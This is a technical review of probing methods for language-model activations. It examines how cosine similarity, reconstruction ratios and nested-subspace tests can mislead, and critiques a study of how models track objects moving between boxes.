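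The relation depends on the details of the calculation. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 when Ying and colleagues used the covariance within classes instead of the total covariance, and to 0.79 when they replaced the trained probes with differences between class averages. On the general language tasks, it fell to 0.002 when they used only the variance of each number, not how the numbers vary together. In simulations with very uneven class frequencies, it was 0.84. They tested only two-class probes, so their results may not carry over to a three-class probe such as the one in the box study.

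In the three-state example, the maximum-margin class vectors for present and removed, (0.125, 1) and (0.125, −1), had an ordinary cosine of −0.97. If the three states are equally common and there is no spread within each state, the variances along the two axes are 3.56 and 0.17. The weighted dot product is then 0.125² × 3.56 − 0.17 = −0.11. Each vector has a weighted squared length of 0.22, so their Mahalanobis cosine is −0.5. The never-present vector, (−0.25, 0), has the same weighted length and the same weighted dot product with each of the other two. All three Mahalanobis cosines therefore equal the symmetric baseline of −0.5.

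The opposition disappears because each class vector scores its own class 1 higher than the others. The correlation between these scores depends only on how common the classes are, not on how the model arranges the activations. If present and removed each made up 3% of the examples, their class vectors would have a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.03 with each other and −0.70 with the vector for never present. The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether a model encodes two states in opposite directions, though it predicts very well whether two probes will produce similar outputs.

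### Above and below, in front and behind

Spatial words come in opposite pairs, so they are a natural place to look for antipodal vectors. A 2025 study compared the vectors for "above" and "below", "left" and "right", and "in front" and "behind", in the full activation space and after projection onto three principal components. At layer 24, the cosine similarity for "in front" and "behind" was 0.11 in the full space but 0.995 after the projection.

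These values are positive, whereas antipodal vectors have a cosine near −1. They support opposition only if the researchers reversed one vector of each pair before comparing them. Without a reversal, 0.995 would mean that the vectors for "in front" and "behind" point in nearly the same direction after projection, as they might if both mainly encoded that the text is about depth. A table of cosines therefore has to state its sign convention. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probes for behaviours such as deception and states that every vector points towards the class in which the behaviour is present, so a value near 1 means that two methods found nearly the same direction.

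Whatever the sign of the cosine, the jump from 0.11 to 0.995 implies that the projection discarded much of the two vectors. Suppose it keeps the same share of the squared length of both, and the discarded parts are at right angles to each other. Then 0.995 times that share must equal 0.11, so the share is about 11%. The share could be larger if the cosine between the discarded parts had the opposite sign to the cosine between the kept parts, but it would be no more than 56%. The near-perfect alignment may therefore describe a small part of what the probes learned.

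Projecting onto so few dimensions also changes how large a cosine to expect by chance. In three dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so half of all pairs have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. Only about one pair in 200 would have a value as extreme as 0.995. But principal components are not chosen at random, and components calculated from the vectors themselves would tend to capture whatever the vectors have in common.

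The researchers also steered the model by changing its activations along its spatial directions to change the relation it expresses. This worked in 74.3% of cases overall but in only 5% for "behind", even though "in front" and "behind" had looked like almost perfect opposites in the three-dimensional projection.

### Characters that cosine similarity misses

The directions along which activations vary most may be only weakly related to the concept being studied. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, using three chat models that played 30 invented characters with different levels of formality, expertise, emotions and fields of interest. Each model produced 600 conversations of 15 replies, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before a reply.

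They then tried to identify the character from the activation. One method was a softmax probe with 30 classes. The other looked for the ten labelled activations with the highest cosine similarity and let them vote. They repeated the vote after projecting the activations onto ten directions that summarise the probe's class vectors, and again after projecting them onto the first ten principal components. The AUROC, averaged over the characters, was:

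| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Vote by cosine similarity | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Vote after projection onto the probe's directions | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Vote after projection onto principal components | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Weighted sums could extract the information about the character, but ordinary cosine similarity missed much of it. Ten well-chosen directions out of 4,096 recovered more than half of the difference, while ten principal components made the vote slightly worse. Projecting probe vectors onto a few principal components, as in the spatial research, similarly risks keeping the wrong directions.

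The activations had a large shared component, with an average cosine between random pairs of 0.35 in Llama, 0.62 in Qwen and 0.21 in Mistral, all far above the value for random vectors. However, centring the activations changed the result of the cosine vote by less than 0.005, so the shared component was not the cause.

The problem did not appear when Sun and colleagues classified the sentiment of single sentences. There, the probe beat the cosine vote by only 0.03 to 0.09, and projecting onto the probe's directions helped little or did harm. They caution that the two settings also differ in other ways, such as the amount of data. Their study compares activations with one another, so it doesn't measure how often the cosine between two class vectors is misleading.

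### Reading a cosine from layer to layer

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trains a probe at every layer of a 28-layer model and compares its weight vector with the difference between the class averages. Both vectors estimate the direction that separates reasoning from memorisation. Their cosine is above 0.95 in the earliest layers, falls to a little over 0.75 near layer 15 and then rises again, with an average of 0.85. The probe's AUROC is at least about 0.99 at every layer, so the dip isn't caused by the probe failing in the middle layers.

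The paper presents this agreement as important because the two methods are so different, but they are less independent than they look, since a short training run on equally common classes leaves a probe close to the difference between the class averages. The two methods also don't generally agree. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies Haufe and colleagues' correction to 150 probes on 25 tasks to recover the encoding direction from the weights. The corrected vector was almost identical to the difference between class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the corrected and uncorrected vectors was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

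A curve can also slope because activations get longer from layer to layer. If all activations become about 3.2 times as long, gradient descent adjusts the probe's scores roughly as if the learning rate were ten times higher. In the three-state example, ten times as much training moved the cosine between present and removed from −0.4 to −0.85. A plot could therefore show the class vectors growing more opposed across layers even if the angles between the activations stayed the same. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical length before training prevents this without changing any angle.

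Neighbouring points on the curve are not independent evidence, because the residual stream carries most of an activation's content from one layer to the next. A dip that lasts for four layers is closer to one observation than to four. If the curve averages over many probes, it can also hide differences between pairs of vectors. An average cosine of −0.5 could mean that every pair is at −0.5, or that half the pairs are antipodal and the rest orthogonal. Plotting the spread as well, as Tang and colleagues do for their 700 object-box pairs, helps distinguish these cases.

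Training a probe several times shows how much noise affects a cosine. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes for the same concept on different subsets of 500 examples and found an average cosine of only 0.25 between them. If each probe's vector is the true direction plus independent noise, probes this unstable would give two exactly opposed concepts a cosine of about −0.25 instead of −1. Probes trained on overlapping data share some of their noise, so the cosine between them can make a direction look more stable than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, even though any two runs shared three quarters of their training examples.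 For differences between class averages, the figure was 0.99.

Changing only the random seed is a weaker test than changing the data. If the training problem has a single best solution and training reaches it, every seed gives the same vector, even if different examples would give a very different one.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the geometry would appear without the concept. The shuffled run needs the same class frequencies, class weights and number of training steps as the real one, and the comparison should cover cosines as well as accuracy. Random directions are a less demanding control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew ten at every layer of six models and found AUROCs close to 0.5. With enough draws, the average will always be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3 and both directions are equally likely. Only the narrow spread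 around 0.5 is informative. Random directions also involve no class weights or training, so they cannot reproduce the cosine of −0.8 that rare classes can produce with shuffled labels.

The class vectors of one softmax probe should be centred before they are compared, and their lengths are worth reporting along with their cosines. Centring makes less sense for separately trained yes-or-no probes, because subtracting their average would create negative cosines that the training didn't produce. For example, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares six probe directions, one per moral foundation, at every layer. It treats an average cosine near 1 as a sign of one general moral direction and an average near 0 as a sign of unrelated ones. If the six vectors were equally long after centring, their average cosine would always be −0.2.

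That paper also tests whether the foundations form two groups of three, by comparing the observed grouping with all 20 possible assignments. The test is exact but weak, because swapping the two groups leaves the difference between within-group and between-group cosines unchanged, so every assignment ties with its swapped version. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, and a single layer can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however clear the pattern.

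## When one class's subspace contains another's

In work on probes, "subspace" can mean the directions that hold information about a single variable, such as the state of the candle in Box 2. It can also mean the directions that one class's vectors, such as all the vectors for "removed", span across hundreds of separate probes. Claims that one class's subspace lies inside another's use the second meaning. This kind of subspace can have hundreds of dimensions, while a single variable needs only a few.

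### How many dimensions one variable needs

A linear classifier can read a variable with K classes from at most K − 1 dimensions. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a way to erase a concept from activations, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. All the linear information therefore lies in the differences between class averages. LEACE represents these with one vector per class:

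p_j(μ_j − μ)

Here p_j is the share of examples in class j, μ_j is their average activation, and μ is the average of all activations. The K vectors add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. For the three states of an object in a box, they span two dimensions, or one if the three averages lie on a line. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the two-class case, where they span one dimension, or none if the averages are equal.

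LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a new classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common tag.

The number of rounds such a method needs can differ from the dimension of the concept. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) gives an example in which a shear of the activation space raises the count from one to two, although the concept occupies a single dimension throughout. It also shows that if researchers estimate that dimension from a limited sample and remove it, a new probe may still read the concept quite well because of estimation error, even though the concept has no second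 dimension.

A similar bound holds for reading directions. *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction* (2024) proves that projecting K Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ onto K − 1 directions can leave them as distinguishable as before. These directions are Σ⁻¹(μ_k − μ_1) for each class k other than the first, where μ_k is the average of class k. They can span a different subspace from the differences between averages, just as a single reading direction can differ from the encoding direction.

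The bound does not apply to nonlinear probes. *MANCE* (2026) notes that even after LEACE makes the class averages equal, a nonlinear probe can recover a concept if one class's activations vary more than the other's along some axis. MANCE's closed-form steps therefore remove up to three dimensions for two-class concepts, instead of one.

Nesting is uninteresting within a single three-class probe. Each class has one vector, which spans a line, and one line can contain another only if they coincide. If the three vectors are centred, the plane through any two always contains the third.

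The box study has 700 probes, one for each pair of 100 objects and seven boxes, so each class has 700 vectors. For CodeLlama-13B, these vectors lie in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Suppose that every "removed" vector is the sum of a part that all removed pairs share, a part for the object and a part for the box. These vectors can then span 1 + 99 + 6 = 106 dimensions, only one of which concerns removal in general. Their rank (the number of dimensions they span) can therefore depend far more on the number of objects than on how the model encodes removal.

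### The reconstruction test

Tang and colleagues compare the classes of their box probes with a low-rank reconstruction test. It takes one class as the source and another as the target:

1. Stack the source class's vectors from all 700 probes into a matrix.
2. Run principal component analysis on the matrix and keep the fewest components that hold 50% of the variance.
3. Project the target class's vectors onto these components.
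4. Divide the length of each projected vector by its original length, which gives the reconstruction ratio, and average over the probes.
5. Swap the source and the target and repeat.

The reconstruction ratio for a vector w is ‖VVᵀw‖/‖w‖, where the columns of V are the k components kept. It is 1 if w lies in the subspace and 0 if w is at a right angle to it.

Suppose the source vectors are (4, 0, 0), (−4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, −3, 0), which span a horizontal plane, and the target vectors are (2, 2, 0) and (−2, −2, 0), which lie on a diagonal line in that plane. The target vectors keep their whole length when we project them onto the plane. The source vectors keep only 71% of theirs when we project them onto the line, because each one is 45 degrees away from it. Researchers therefore read a lopsided result as a sign that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. Tang and colleagues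 expected this pattern between removed and never-present objects, and report one in early layers, where the ranks of the classes also differed.

The 50% threshold can make the test miss real nesting. In the example, the first component of the source vectors already holds 64% of their variance, so the test would discard the second component. The target vectors would then also keep 71% of their length, and the two directions would look the same.

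The threshold also limits how high a ratio we can expect. If a set of vectors averages zero, the components that hold half its variance also hold half its total squared length. So even when we project a class onto its own components, the typical ratio is only √0.5, or about 0.71. Another class can score higher if its vectors lie mostly along the leading components. A plot of reconstruction ratios is easier to interpret if it includes each class's ratio with itself.

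Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average vector. If every vector for "removed" has a shared part, an object part and a box part, this subtraction eliminates the shared part, and the components describe only differences between objects and between boxes. Two classes could then pass the test for nested subspaces because both use the same object directions, and the result would be weak evidence about removal in general. A singular value decomposition without this subtraction would keep the shared part.

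### How rank makes the result lopsided

A difference in rank alone can make the two ratios differ. The squared entries of a random unit vector in d dimensions average 1/d, so projecting the vector onto k dimensions keeps about √(k/d) of its length.

Suppose one class has a subspace of rank 200 and another has an unrelated subspace of rank 50, both in 5,120 dimensions. Vectors from the smaller subspace keep √(200/5,120) = 0.20 of their length when projected onto the larger, while vectors from the larger keep √(50/5,120) = 0.10 when projected onto the smaller. The smaller subspace therefore appears to fit into the larger twice as well as the larger fits into the smaller, even though neither contains the other.

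Both ratios are low in this case, but even unrelated subspaces give higher ones if the probe vectors stay within far fewer than 5,120 dimensions:

| Dimensions available to both classes | Projection onto rank 200 | Projection onto rank 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

The ratios differ by a factor of two in every row, and they would do so even if the subspaces were related. To see why, choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, take the dot product of every vector from one set with every vector from the other, and add up the squares. Call the total S. It doesn't depend on which class is the source. If the vectors of a class are spread evenly over its k dimensions, the share of their squared length that lies in the other subspace is S/k. For classes A and B, the two reconstruction ratios are therefore

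√(S/k_B) for B projected onto A, and √(S/k_A) for A projected onto B

Dividing one ratio by the other gives √(k_A/k_B), whatever the value of S. With ranks of 200 and 50, this is 2. The ratios are 1 and 0.5 if the smaller subspace lies wholly inside the larger one, and 0.20 and 0.10 if the two are unrelated. The size of the ratios, compared with a suitable baseline, is evidence about the overlap, but the fact that they differ is evidence only that the ranks differ.

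Real class vectors are not spread evenly, and with a 50% threshold the test's components leave out half their variance, so the factor will not be exactly √(k_A/k_B). That value is still a better starting point than 1.

Noise can also raise a class's rank. Independent errors in 700 vectors point in up to 700 different directions, so a class with noisier vectors needs more components to reach half its variance. Those extra components also capture more of every other class.

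### Vectors that sum to zero

The class vectors of a softmax probe are not independent, which can make their subspaces nested even when there is no nesting in the model. If the three vectors of each probe add up to zero, the never-present vector is the negative of the sum of the other two. The never-present vectors will therefore usually vary across probes in every direction in which the present or removed vectors do.

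Suppose the vectors for "removed" vary evenly over 50 dimensions, and those for "present" vary independently over 150 dimensions orthogonal to those 50. All the vectors have length 1, and each set averages zero. The vectors for "never present" then vary over all 200 dimensions. Half their variance falls in the 50 "removed" dimensions and half in the 150 "present" ones, so each "removed" dimension has three times as much variance as each "present" one. The first 50 principal components therefore span the "removed" dimensions and reach the 50% threshold exactly.

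The vectors for "removed" therefore have a reconstruction ratio of 1 when we project them onto the components for "never present". In the other direction, the test keeps 25 of the 50 "removed" dimensions, and the ratio is 0.5. The vectors for "present" have a ratio of 0 because the test discards all their dimensions. "Removed" appears to lie completely inside "never present", and "present" appears to lie completely outside it, although the two differ only in how many dimensions their vectors vary over.

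The constraint is looser for the box probes, whose vectors don't have to sum exactly to zero. Running the same test on probes trained with shuffled labels would show how much nesting the training procedure produces on its own.

### Better tests of nesting

Keeping the same number of components for both classes removes the effect of rank. But subspaces of equal dimension can be nested only if they are identical, so comparing them at a single equal rank measures overlap, not containment. One way to test for containment is to hold the target's rank fixed, for example at 50, and raise the source's from 50 to 200. If the target lies inside the source, the ratio should approach 1 at a much lower source rank than a random subspace would need.

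Random subspaces drawn from all 5,120 dimensions are too weak a baseline, because almost any two sets of probe vectors will overlap more than they do. Drawing them from the span of all the probes' vectors, or using probes trained on shuffled labels, gives a stricter comparison. LEACE uses random subspaces of matching rank for a related purpose, to check that the damage from erasing a concept doesn't come just from removing that many dimensions.

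Principal angles describe the relation between two subspaces in more detail than a single ratio. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B.

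The smaller subspace lies inside the larger one exactly when all the principal angles between them are zero. Two pairs of subspaces can have the same average angle even if only one pair shares a direction. For example, the floor and a wall of a room are planes that share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, which average 45 degrees. The average is the same for two planes in four dimensions whose principal angles are both 45 degrees, but those planes share no line.

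Park and colleagues used principal angles to compare their probes for the right answer to a multiple-choice question with those for the answer the model will choose. They centred the class vectors first, so a probe with four answer options spans at most three dimensions. The average angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 in later ones. Random subspaces of the same rank gave 88.7 degrees. For eight sets of questions, they also compared the average angle with how often the model's answer differed from that of the right-answer probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, sets with larger angles had more disagreement (rank correlation 0.976). In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.619, which could easily be chance with eight points (p = 0.106).

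Subspaces at nearly right angles may still carry similar information. Park and colleagues projected activations onto each of their two subspaces and compared the projections using centred kernel alignment, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if the same examples are close together in both projections. The scores were between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. Projections onto subspaces that barely overlap can be correlated because the activations vary strongly along only some directions.

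In the probe for the candle and Box 2, the vectors for "removed" and "never present" come from the same training activations, so both may include directions specific to candles. These shared directions could inflate the ratio. Finding the source components from 80 objects and projecting the target vectors of the other 20 onto them would prevent this. If the overlap disappears on new objects, the classes share what the model encodes about particular objects rather than a general direction for an object's state.

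None of these measures shows whether a probe would still work inside the other class's subspace. In the earlier three-state example, the maximum-margin class vectors for present and removed were (0.125, 1) and (0.125, −1), and the one for never present was (−0.25, 0), with a bias of 1. If we project onto axis 2 alone, the vectors for present and removed keep 99% of their length. But the present activation, (4, 0.5), becomes (0, 0.5), which scores 0.5 for present, −0.5 for removed and 1 for never present. Never present also scores highest for the projected removed activation, so the probe labels all three states as never present.

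Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* by measuring accuracy after the projection. They trained linear probes on the activations of three vision models to estimate the depth of each part of an image, choosing among, for example, 256 depth ranges. They then used a singular value decomposition to find the k most important directions in the probe's weights, projected the activations onto them, and ran the original probe without retraining it. As controls, they used k random directions and the residual, which is what remains after removing the k important directions.

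The probe for the model MAE kept more than 98% of its accuracy with 32 directions, while the one for DINOv2 needed at least 64. With either the random or the residual control, accuracy stayed below 0.18, compared with 0.60 for the full MAE probe and 0.92 for the full DINOv2 probe. The random control is rather easy to beat, because a probe that hasn't been retrained will usually fail when most of each activation is missing. The residual control is more informative because it keeps nearly all the dimensions. Even so, a probe with 256 outputs can use at most 256 directions, so 32 should be compared with 256, not with the thousands of dimensions in the activations.

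Zhou and colleagues also retrained the probes from three random starting points. For DINOv2, the leading k directions spanned almost the same subspace each time for k up to 16, with a similarity above 0.93, but similarity was low for k of 64 or more. A nesting test that keeps 200 components may therefore compare many directions that would change with retraining.

For the box probes, the equivalent test would be to project activations onto the components for the "never present" class and check whether the original probes can still identify removed objects. If they can't, training new probes on the projected activations would show whether the information is missing or the original weights just don't work on the projected activations.

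### Nested subspaces in language models

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for nested subspaces in the older language models ELMo and BERT. They projected each word's activation onto d dimensions and used a small neural network to predict a label from the result, training the projection and the network together. They increased d until accuracy was within five percentage points of the best they could reach.

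Ten or fewer dimensions were enough to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in every layer tested, out of 768 dimensions in BERT and 1,024 in ELMo. At layer 8 of BERT, seven dimensions gave an accuracy of 88%. When the tags were assigned to words arbitrarily, the same layer needed 256 dimensions and reached only 75%, which shows that the low dimension isn't just a property of the activations as a whole. These results are consistent with the K − 1 bound, which sets an upper limit of 44 dimensions here. A nonlinear probe can separate many classes in a few dimensions, and linear probes did slightly worse in these experiments.

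Hernandez and Andreas then searched for smaller subspaces inside the one for all tags. They projected every activation onto the lowest-dimensional subspace, of at most ten dimensions, that met their accuracy threshold. They looked within it for a subspace that could distinguish four kinds of noun from each other and from all other words, and then within that for a still smaller one for two kinds of proper noun. They did the same for six kinds of verb and then three present-tense forms. The target accuracy was 95%. In the layers where this worked, the noun and verb subspaces had about half as many dimensions as the one for all tags. In layers 0, 1 and 4 of BERT, they found no low-dimensional subspace for nouns inside the larger one.

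The nesting is partly built into the method, because each search was restricted to the previous subspace. The result is still informative because the search could fail, and it did in those three layers. However, telling four noun tags apart is easier than assigning all 45 tags, and would probably need fewer dimensions even if nouns had no special place in the model. Repeating the search with four unrelated tags would show how much of the reduction comes from having fewer labels.

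In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of meaning in four newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their data cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. One chain runs from Osaka to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the activation for the lower concept to a later activation for the one above it, using only examples the model could answer correctly. They then inverted each map to get one direction for each higher concept, such as "part of Japan", in the space of the lower concepts' activations.

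To test these directions, they matched each activation to the higher concept whose direction had the largest dot product with it. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations. It averaged 0.75 over the five domains, compared with 0.56 for a linear classifier and 0.39 for averaging the activations of the lower concepts. The linear classifier had an advantage because it was trained on some of the test data, which it needed to predict unseen labels.

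Sakata and colleagues also varied the rank of the inverted map. Performance, which combined accuracy with success at changing the model's predictions, peaked at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. They describe this as relatively low-dimensional, which is true compared with the size of an activation but not with the number of concepts the directions have to distinguish. The data include 263 classes at the country level and 461 groups of organisms at the corresponding level, so the K − 1 bound would already limit some of these subspaces to a few hundred dimensions.

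To compare domains, they used an overlap measure for subspaces of equal rank r:

overlap(A, B) = ‖V_AᵀV_B‖²_F / r

Here the columns of each matrix, V_A and V_B, are perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, so it is 1 for identical subspaces. For random subspaces of rank r in d dimensions, it is about r/d, which is 0.05 for rank 200 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Sakata and colleagues found consistently lower overlap between domains than within them. Directions from one domain could often classify concepts in another, but they were much worse at changing the model's predictions there.

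The concept vectors were still arranged similarly across domains. They grouped first by branch, with African places in one group and Asian places in another, and then often by level within each branch. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes formed by these vectors using a topological distance that doesn't require matching individual points. The distance was typically between 0.3 and 2.5 for two hierarchical domains, and around 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text such as film reviews.

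These results do not show that the subspace for a specific concept lies inside that of a more general one. The overlap measure gives the same value in both directions and can't detect containment between subspaces of different sizes. Japan is part of Asia, but a model can encode that fact with vectors that cluster together, without the subspace for Japan lying inside the subspace for Asia.

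## The box experiment: present, removed and never-present objects

Tang and colleagues used most of their probing to test whether a language model updates a record of the boxes as it reads, or works out a box's contents only when the text requires them. This question comes before any about geometry, and its answer limits what "removed" can mean at any one token.

### No running record of the boxes

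The first probes used the activation at "the", the last token before the model names an object. One set had 100 probes, one per object, and each predicted which of the seven boxes held its object, if any. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, these probes were right for fewer than 30% of the objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing.

A second set of probes classified only whether the object was in the box that the last sentence is about. They were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A third set identified which objects the text had mentioned at all. At the end of the text, the activation therefore seems to encode the contents of that one box and a list of the mentioned objects that isn't sorted by box.

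Tang and colleagues found that probes could read the box's earlier contents around the same layers as its final contents, but less accurately. If the model had applied the operations one after another in successive layers, probes for the earlier contents should have worked best in earlier layers.

They also checked whether the model updates a box's contents at each operation that changes them. For this they trained probes on the last layer, at the box numbers inside the operations:

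| Model and token | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probes found, and precision is the share of the objects they reported that were in the box. The accuracies are almost equal because most of the labels are "not present", but recall and precision show that the probes inside the operations mostly failed. The probes covered only the last layer, so this test alone can't rule out a record in an earlier one.

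### 700 probes at two tokens

Tang and colleagues looked for a removal signal by training their 700 three-way probes on activations from CodeLlama-13B (40 layers) and Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers). One set of probes uses the activation at the object's token in each phrase, and another uses the activation at the box number. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", these tokens are "jar" and "2".

Neither model does the task reliably in this plain form. After one operation on the box in question, CodeLlama named exactly the right objects for 12.6% of non-empty boxes, and Llama did so for 28.8% of all boxes. Adding instructions and two worked examples raised Llama's figure to 91.3%, but the activations used for the probes came from texts without the instructions or examples.

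Training used Adam for five passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 1,024 examples and no weight decay. Each class was weighted by the inverse of its frequency. The study's two-class and eight-class probes trained for 64 passes at ten times that learning rate, though on a smaller sample of texts. After only five passes, the class vectors may still have been changing direction, and without weight decay nothing keeps their sum near zero. Sarfati and colleagues did use weight decay for their probes.

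The training set contains 2,250 sequences of up to 12 operations, drawn equally from "put", "remove" and "move". That makes about 27,000 operations, of which about 18,000 take something out of a box. Spread over 700 pairs, these give each probe about 26 removals, or somewhat more because some operations take out several objects.

The researchers saved each sequence at every length from one to 12 operations, with a question about each box, so the same phrase recurs many times. A phrase always produces the same activation when the text before it is the same, so each class vector for "removed" is based on a few dozen distinct activations, each with 5,120 numbers in CodeLlama.

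When a phrase names one object and one box, the other 699 pairs have the label "does not exist". Probes that always predicted this label would be right 99.9% of the time, so Tang and colleagues focus on accuracy for the pair in the current phrase.

That measure also has a weakness, because the pair in the current phrase is always either present or removed. For example, a text with one object per phrase and 12 operations, four of each kind, has 23 such pairs: seven from the descriptions, four from puts, four from removals and eight from moves, since each move changes two boxes. Fifteen of these pairs are present, so answering "present" every time would score 65%. A probe that used the operation but ignored the box could do much better. The accuracy for the current object over all seven boxes, which Tang and colleagues also plot, is the better check on whether a probe identifies the box the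 phrase is about.

### Accuracy at the object and at the box number

In CodeLlama, accuracy for the pair in the current phrase is high at both tokens and higher at the box number. The removal signal is clearest between about layers 5 and 10. Llama's probes also do well in early layers and are close to their best at layer 10. Most of these accuracies are reported only as curves, but the maximum for Llama's probes at the object token is given as about 0.84.

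Most errors at the object token come from moves. In "Move the apple in Box 1 to Box 3", the apple is removed from Box 1 and present in Box 3, but "apple" comes before both box numbers. A third of the operations are moves, and guessing between "present" and "removed" gets half of those wrong. Tang and colleagues conclude that about 0.84 is the highest accuracy possible at this token. Counting pairs instead of operations gives nearly the same maximum, because getting four of the eight move pairs wrong leaves 19 of 23 right, or 0.83.

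However, the ceiling applies only if the activation at "apple" doesn't reveal where the apple is. The text has already put the apple in Box 1, and the data contain only possible moves, so a probe that could decode the apple's location could predict that Box 1 is about to lose it. It could label every other box "present", because the measure scores only the box that receives the apple. The probes reach the ceiling but don't exceed it, which suggests that they can't decode the location at this token. That fits the results from the other probes, which showed no running record.

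At layer 5 of CodeLlama, accuracy at the box number falls roughly linearly as the text goes on, but accuracy at the object token stays almost perfect throughout if moves are left out. The two tokens differ in the same way in Llama.

Tang and colleagues take the decline to mean that the signal at the box number weakens with each further operation. Two features of the data could add to the decline. The first seven phrases are all descriptions, whose pairs are always present, so comparing them with later phrases mixes position with phrase type. Also, the first operation of a sequence occurs in all 12 of its saved lengths, while the last occurs in only one. If the probes trained on every saved length, late phrases had much less influence on them. Neither feature fully explains the decline, because the object token comes from the same texts and shows none. Training new probes on late phrases alone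 would show whether the signal has weakened or has only moved away from the direction the original probes use.

### Removal signals stay in their own phrase

Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama keeps a running record of removals. If it did, then in the text "Remove the apple from Box 1. Remove the banana from Box 2," a probe at the "2" could be used to detect that the apple is gone from Box 1. They trained a second set of probes in the same way as the first, but with labels that carry over from phrase to phrase.

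Over all the pairs mentioned so far, these probes were right about 33% of the time, which is chance for three classes. They were also much less accurate than the original probes on the pair in the current phrase. The activations were the same, so the new labels must have caused this drop. Each probe now had to recognise its pair at many tokens where it could detect no trace of it, and Tang and colleagues suggest that this noise disrupted what the probe would otherwise have learned. The same noise could have hidden a faint record of earlier removals. But the eight-way probes and the probes inside the operations failed separately, which makes a strong, linearly readable record unlikely.

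The model still has access to the earlier removal even though later activations lack it. Attention can retrieve information from the activation at "apple" in the first sentence when the model processes the question about a box in the last sentence.

### Opposed vectors and lopsided ratios

The structural analysis covers only the probes at the box number. Tang and colleagues plotted the cosines, the reconstruction ratios and each class's rank at every layer, where rank is the number of principal components needed to explain 50% of the class's variance. They give no table of values for these curves and describe the main cosine result in words, as "close to antipodal".

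Just before layer 5, CodeLlama's vectors for present and removed objects point in nearly opposite directions, and both are closer to a right angle with the never-present vector. The reconstruction ratios there are asymmetric, with removed vectors keeping more of their length when projected onto the never-present components than never-present vectors keep when projected onto the removed components. Between layers 0 and 5, the removed class needs the fewest components and the never-present class needs the most. The paper also reports opposed vectors for present and removed objects in Llama.

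They expected the vectors for "removed" to be more similar to those for "exists" than to those for "does not exist". They also expected the "removed" and "exists" vectors to lie largely in a low-dimensional subspace spanned by the "does not exist" vectors. They conclude that the results confirm their intuition.

### Opposite is not more similar

Antipodal vectors have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible value. If the vectors for present and removed have a cosine near −1, and each has a cosine near 0 with the vector for never present, then removed is more similar to never present than to present. The prediction failed as worded.

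It succeeds only if the sign doesn't matter. At a cosine of −0.9, 81% of one vector's squared length lies along the line through the other, so the two share an axis but point in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they describe the vectors in Llama as "closer (antipodal)". But moving along that axis raises the score for one class and lowers it for the other.

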